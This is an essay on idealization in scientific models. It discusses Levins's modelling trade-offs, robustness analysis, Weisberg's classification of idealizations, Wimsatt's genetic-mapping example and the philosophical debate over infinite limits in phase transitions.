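In *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), Lewis Carroll describes mapmakers who make a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers complain that it would shut out the sunlight, so people use the country as its own map. Jorge Luis Borges tells a similar story about an empire whose cartographers make a map as large as the empire. Later generations find it useless and abandon it to the weather.

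A useful model has to omit details, but scientists also include assumptions they know to be false. Physicists assume frictionless surfaces, for example, and biologists assume infinitely large populations. Philosophers call these assumptions idealizations. They disagree about how idealizations can produce knowledge and what separates good ones from bad ones.

### Generality, realism and precision

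Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that a complete model of an ecological community might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Even if a computer could solve the equations, the answer would mean nothing to a person. Levins concluded that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision together, so modelers sacrifice one of them.

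| Sacrificed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | A model of one fish stock, with carefully measured parameters | Exact short-term predictions for that stock |
| Realism | Predator-prey equations that omit time lags | Exact results for a wide class of systems |
| Precision | Graphs that show only whether a quantity rises or falls | Predictions such as "more in the tropics than in temperate regions" |

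Levins didn't define the three terms. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, supplied definitions and used them against him. They call a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more variables known to have an effect. Now compare two equations for the growth of a population N:

dN/dt = rN and dN/dt = rN + αN².

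The second equation reduces to the first when α = 0, and it also covers crowding. Adding a term therefore makes the model both more general and more realistic, which seems to contradict the trade-off.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answers that he denied only that modelers can maximize generality, realism and precision together, and that a poor model can improve in all three. He asks why anyone would stop adding terms if extra terms always helped. He also denies that zero is just another value of α, because the population levels off at −r/α with any negative α but grows forever with α = 0. Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. For example, plants need nutrients, but a model that lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

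Later defenders stress the modeler's limits. Jay Odenbaugh argues in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* that the trade-off arises because biological systems are complex and our abilities are limited. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, similarly reads Levins as claiming that a model with all three virtues would be unmanageable. This reading fits Levins's wording, and Orzack and Sober's example does not refute it. It also means that the trade-off isn't fixed, because a faster computer can make a larger model manageable, though it would not make the model's output easier for a person to understand.

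Levins simplified complex systems by replacing many detailed variables with a few "sufficient parameters", such as the overall uncertainty of an environment. These parameters should contain most of the important information about events at their own level, which is an informal version of closure.

### Agreement among false models

A model's result may depend on its false assumptions. Levins therefore proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result that they all share a robust theorem, because it is less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

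A standard example concerns a pesticide that kills both an insect pest and its predator. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey, V, and predators, P, change according to

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = baVP − mP,

where r is the prey's growth rate, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, b is the rate at which they turn prey into offspring, and m is their death rate. The average numbers are V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. A pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the predators decline and the pest becomes more common.

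With r = 0.5, m = 0.3, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the simple model has an equilibrium of 300 prey and 50 predators. If a pesticide kills each species at a rate of 0.1, the equilibrium shifts to 400 prey and 40 predators. This model assumes that prey never run short of food. If crowding instead stops their growth at 1,000, the pesticide shifts the equilibrium from 300 prey and 35 predators to 400 and 20. The figures differ, but in both cases the pesticide leaves more prey and fewer predators.

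Levins contrasts this with a fragile result, that species with a high growth rate r have smaller average populations. This result follows from a common growth equation, in which a high r also makes an overcrowded population decline faster. The result reverses if outside predators kill a fixed fraction p of the population. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is its limit without predators, so a higher r means more animals.

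Orzack and Sober object that agreement among models proves little. If one of the models is known to be true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their shared conclusion may be false. Levins replies that the models are only partly false. If their shared core gives the same result with every plausible set of simplifications, the result depends on the core, which observation then has to support.

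Some philosophers argue further that agreement among models makes their shared result more likely to be true, because the agreement would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, explains why this argument works for instruments but not for models. If bathroom scales from several manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the person's weight explains the agreement because it caused every reading. Facts about the world do not cause the outputs of equations in a comparable way. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* adds that models may agree on a false result because they all share a false component.

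The pesticide example shows how this could happen. All the models assume that predators become more numerous when prey do. Suppose that migration instead keeps the predators at 35. In the version with crowding, the pesticide then reduces the prey from 300 to 100. Agreement among the models, however many there were, would not reveal the error because they would all share the false assumption.

*Robustness Analysis* (2006), by Michael Weisberg, treats a robust theorem as a conditional claim: if the core structure is present and nothing interferes, the result follows. This is the most defensible version of robustness analysis. It makes testing easier by identifying which assumptions a scientist needs to check, but the evidence still has to come from observation or experiment.

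### Three kinds of idealization

Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) classifies idealizations by why scientists use them.

In Galilean idealization, scientists make a false assumption so that a problem is easier to solve, and they intend to remove the assumption later. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, assumes that the pendulum swings through a tiny angle. It gives a period of 2.006 seconds for a one-meter pendulum. To correct the formula for a real swing of θ radians to each side, a physicist multiplies it by 1 + θ²/16, plus smaller terms. This correction removes the idealization and shows how much error it caused, which is 0.2% for a swing of 10 degrees and 1.7% for 30 degrees.

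Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that matter most to a phenomenon, and scientists may never want to put the rest back. The Ising model of a magnet replaces each atom with an arrow that points up or down and has lower energy when it points the same way as its neighbors. At high temperatures, random motion keeps the arrows disordered. In two or more dimensions, cooling the model below a critical temperature makes most of the arrows line up, which represents the material becoming magnetic. The model omits nearly everything about real atoms, but it shows that a tendency of neighbors to align is enough to produce this change.

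The third kind uses several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose. Nuclear physicists can treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, in which particles interact strongly with their neighbors. This explains why large nuclei can split, since the electrical repulsion between protons works against the drop's surface tension. In the shell model, the particles instead move almost independently in separate orbits. Unlike the liquid drop model, it explains why nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons are unusually stable. Walmsley objects in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that Weisberg's category misdescribes ensemble modeling, where scientists run many models of the same system together.

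### How false models lead to better ones

A false model can also help scientists find what it is missing. Wimsatt's *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* lists twelve such uses and illustrates most of them with early work on genes. Before an animal passes on its chromosomes, each pair swaps segments at points called crossovers, so genes that are far apart on a chromosome are more likely to be separated. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used how often genes were separated to map their order in fruit flies.

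J. B. S. Haldane gave a formula for this in 1919. He assumed that crossovers occur independently at random. Two crossovers between a pair of genes put them back together, so observers miss the exchange. The frequency of separation is then

R = ½(1 − e^(−2D)),

where D is the average number of crossovers between the genes. One map unit is a distance of D = 0.01.

The formula correctly predicts that R is close to D at short distances and approaches 50% at long ones. But at 23 map units it gives 18%, while in Hermann Muller's fruit-fly data R was still almost equal to D. The flies must have had fewer double crossovers than the formula assumes, which suggests that one crossover prevents others nearby. Wimsatt even estimates the range of this interference. The formula visibly departs from a straight line at about 5 units and the data do so at about 23, so interference extends over roughly 18 units.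 (The fruit-fly researchers had already inferred interference from missing double crossovers, so this is a reconstruction of how the formula can help, and not of how they found it.)

William Castle's rival model was false in a less useful way. Castle built it out of wire, making the distance between genes proportional to how often they separated. For the two most distant genes in Muller's data, this method predicted a separation rate of 49.3%, but the observed rate was 41.6%. Muller showed that bending the model to correct the longest distance made the shorter ones wrong.

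Wimsatt explains the difference by arguing that scientists can learn from a model's failure only if they can trace the error to a particular assumption. They could trace the failure of Haldane's formula to its assumption that crossovers are independent, but they could not repair any part of the wire model to fit the data. Tuned climate models can also be hard to learn from, because an error in one parametrization may cancel an error in another.

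### What idealizations contribute to an explanation

Boiling water is a good test of the main philosophical positions. Statistical physics defines a phase transition as a temperature at which the free energy has a kink or some other break in smoothness. Free energy is −kT ln Σ e^(−E/kT), where the sum is over all possible states and E is the energy of each. In standard models with a finite number of particles, this formula gives a smooth curve. By this definition, then, only an infinite system has a phase transition, even though real water boils in finite amounts.

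A simplified system, in which all the particles change phase together, shows how both facts can be true. If one phase has a lower free energy than the other by 0.001 kT per particle, the odds in favor of that phase are e^(0.001N) to 1 for N particles.

| Number of particles | Chance of finding the favored phase |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |
| Infinite | 100% |

A glass of water has about 10²⁵ molecules, so treating the number as infinite makes no measurable difference to how sharp the change is.

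This fits Michael Strevens's view that an idealization marks a factor that makes no difference to what scientists want to explain. Calling the number of molecules infinite conveys that the exact number is irrelevant. But being finite does make a difference if scientists want to explain a literal kink, so Strevens's account works only if they want to explain the very abrupt change that people observe.

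Robert Batterman argues that some idealizations are indispensable. His strongest evidence is universality: very different materials behave alike near a critical point. As many fluids approach the temperature at which liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, the difference in density between the two shrinks as roughly the 0.33 power of the distance from that temperature. The magnetization of certain magnets follows the same power. Physicists explain this by repeatedly merging small blocks of particles into single units and observing which details stop mattering. The idealization is to treat the system as infinite so that the merging can continue forever, whereas a cube of 10²⁴ particles is reduced to a single unit after about 27 rounds if each round halves the number along every side.

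John Norton replies by distinguishing approximations from idealizations. An approximation describes the real system inexactly, while an idealization, in his sense, introduces another system to stand in for it. In *Infinite Idealizations*, he explains that the systems in question always have finitely many components, and that some of their properties approach stable values as the number of components grows. A physicist can calculate the limit of those values without supposing that an infinite system exists. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches zero as the radius r grows, although there is no infinitely large sphere.

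Norton's reply seems right about the abruptness of boiling. Batterman is right that physicists rely on the limit to explain universality, but this shows only that a mathematical operation is indispensable, not that the explanation needs a false belief about how many molecules there are.

Other critics of indispensability hold that only the true parts of a model explain the phenomenon. In the boiling example, the true part would be that any large enough system changes phase within a tiny range of temperatures. Collin Rice's *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* objects that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into accurate parts that explain and inaccurate parts that don't matter. The Ising model partly supports him, since a fluid contains no arrows. His *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that a thoroughly distorted model can still inform us about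 a real system if both belong to a class whose members have the same large-scale behavior.

But the calculation with blocks also shows what the members of such a class have in common, mainly the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the ordering. Someone who thinks false models explain through their true parts can say that these features provide the explanation. Rice's objection is therefore more serious for models without a comparable theory of which details matter.

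Angela Potochnik holds that idealizations are a permanent part of science because people with limited minds use them to find causal patterns in a complicated world. On this view, physicists would keep the infinite limit even if a computer could track every molecule, because the limit makes the pattern visible. This is plausible, and it resembles resource-rational analysis, which also evaluates a method by what a limited mind can do with it. Potochnik's account explains why people need idealizations but doesn't by itself distinguish helpful ones from misleading ones.

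In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Catherine Elgin argues that understanding doesn't have to consist of truths, and that models let us understand reality in ways that the unvarnished truth would not. She discusses the speed of sound in a sample of air, where conditions vary throughout, so scientists have to treat them as uniform to state a single speed. Similarly, an infinite system shows a perfectly sharp difference between phases, which helps a student notice the almost perfectly sharp one in a kettle.

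Doyle, Egan and colleagues call Elgin's side non-factivist and its opponents quasi-factivist, and say that confusion about the relevant science has harmed the debate. The two sides disagree less about phase transitions than one would expect from their labels. A student who believed that the kettle contained infinitely many molecules would understand it worse than one who knew why the number could be treated as infinite. The false assumption is useful, but using it well requires true beliefs about how the model relates to the kettle.

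### Judging a false model

Scientists can seldom remove an idealization completely to see what difference it makes. Nobody can calculate the motion of 10²⁵ molecules, for example. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have set too strict a standard by expecting complete removal. Using examples from physics, they identify at least three kinds of procedure that can justify an idealization without fully restoring a realistic description. The table of particle numbers illustrates the general idea, since a physicist who sees the results approach the infinite case at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 particles has good reason to trust the idealization for larger systems of the same kind.

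A modeler should specify the purpose of a false model before relying on it. The small-angle formula for a pendulum is good enough for a classroom experiment with a 10-degree swing. A clockmaker who used it for the same swing would build a clock that loses nearly three minutes a day.

The modeler also needs to know the range over which the model is accurate enough for that purpose. Suppose a modeler of the three-bit world assumes that the light never changes, or that the season never does. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each assumption overstates the chance that the variable will have its present value at a later step.

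| Assumption | 1 step ahead | 10 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light never changes | 1 | 9 | 43 |
| The season never changes | 10 | 45 | 50 |

A forecaster who can accept an error of 10 points can use the first assumption for ten steps but the second for only one. But assuming the season never changes does no harm to an agent choosing its next action from memory, because the best choice is still to match the present season. The same assumption would be disastrous for an agent offered the earlier bet, which costs 20 if the season changes.

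A model with a large error can still be useful if the direction of the error is known. These assumptions always overstate persistence, so a bet on no change that looks unprofitable under them is certainly unprofitable. If the bet looks profitable, evaluating it takes a better model. Two models with opposite errors can bound the true value on both sides. At 50 map units, Haldane's formula has too many double crossovers and gives a separation rate of 32%, while a model that allows no double crossovers gives 50%. Both models are false, but if the real chromosome lies between these extremes, its rate must be between 32% and 50%.
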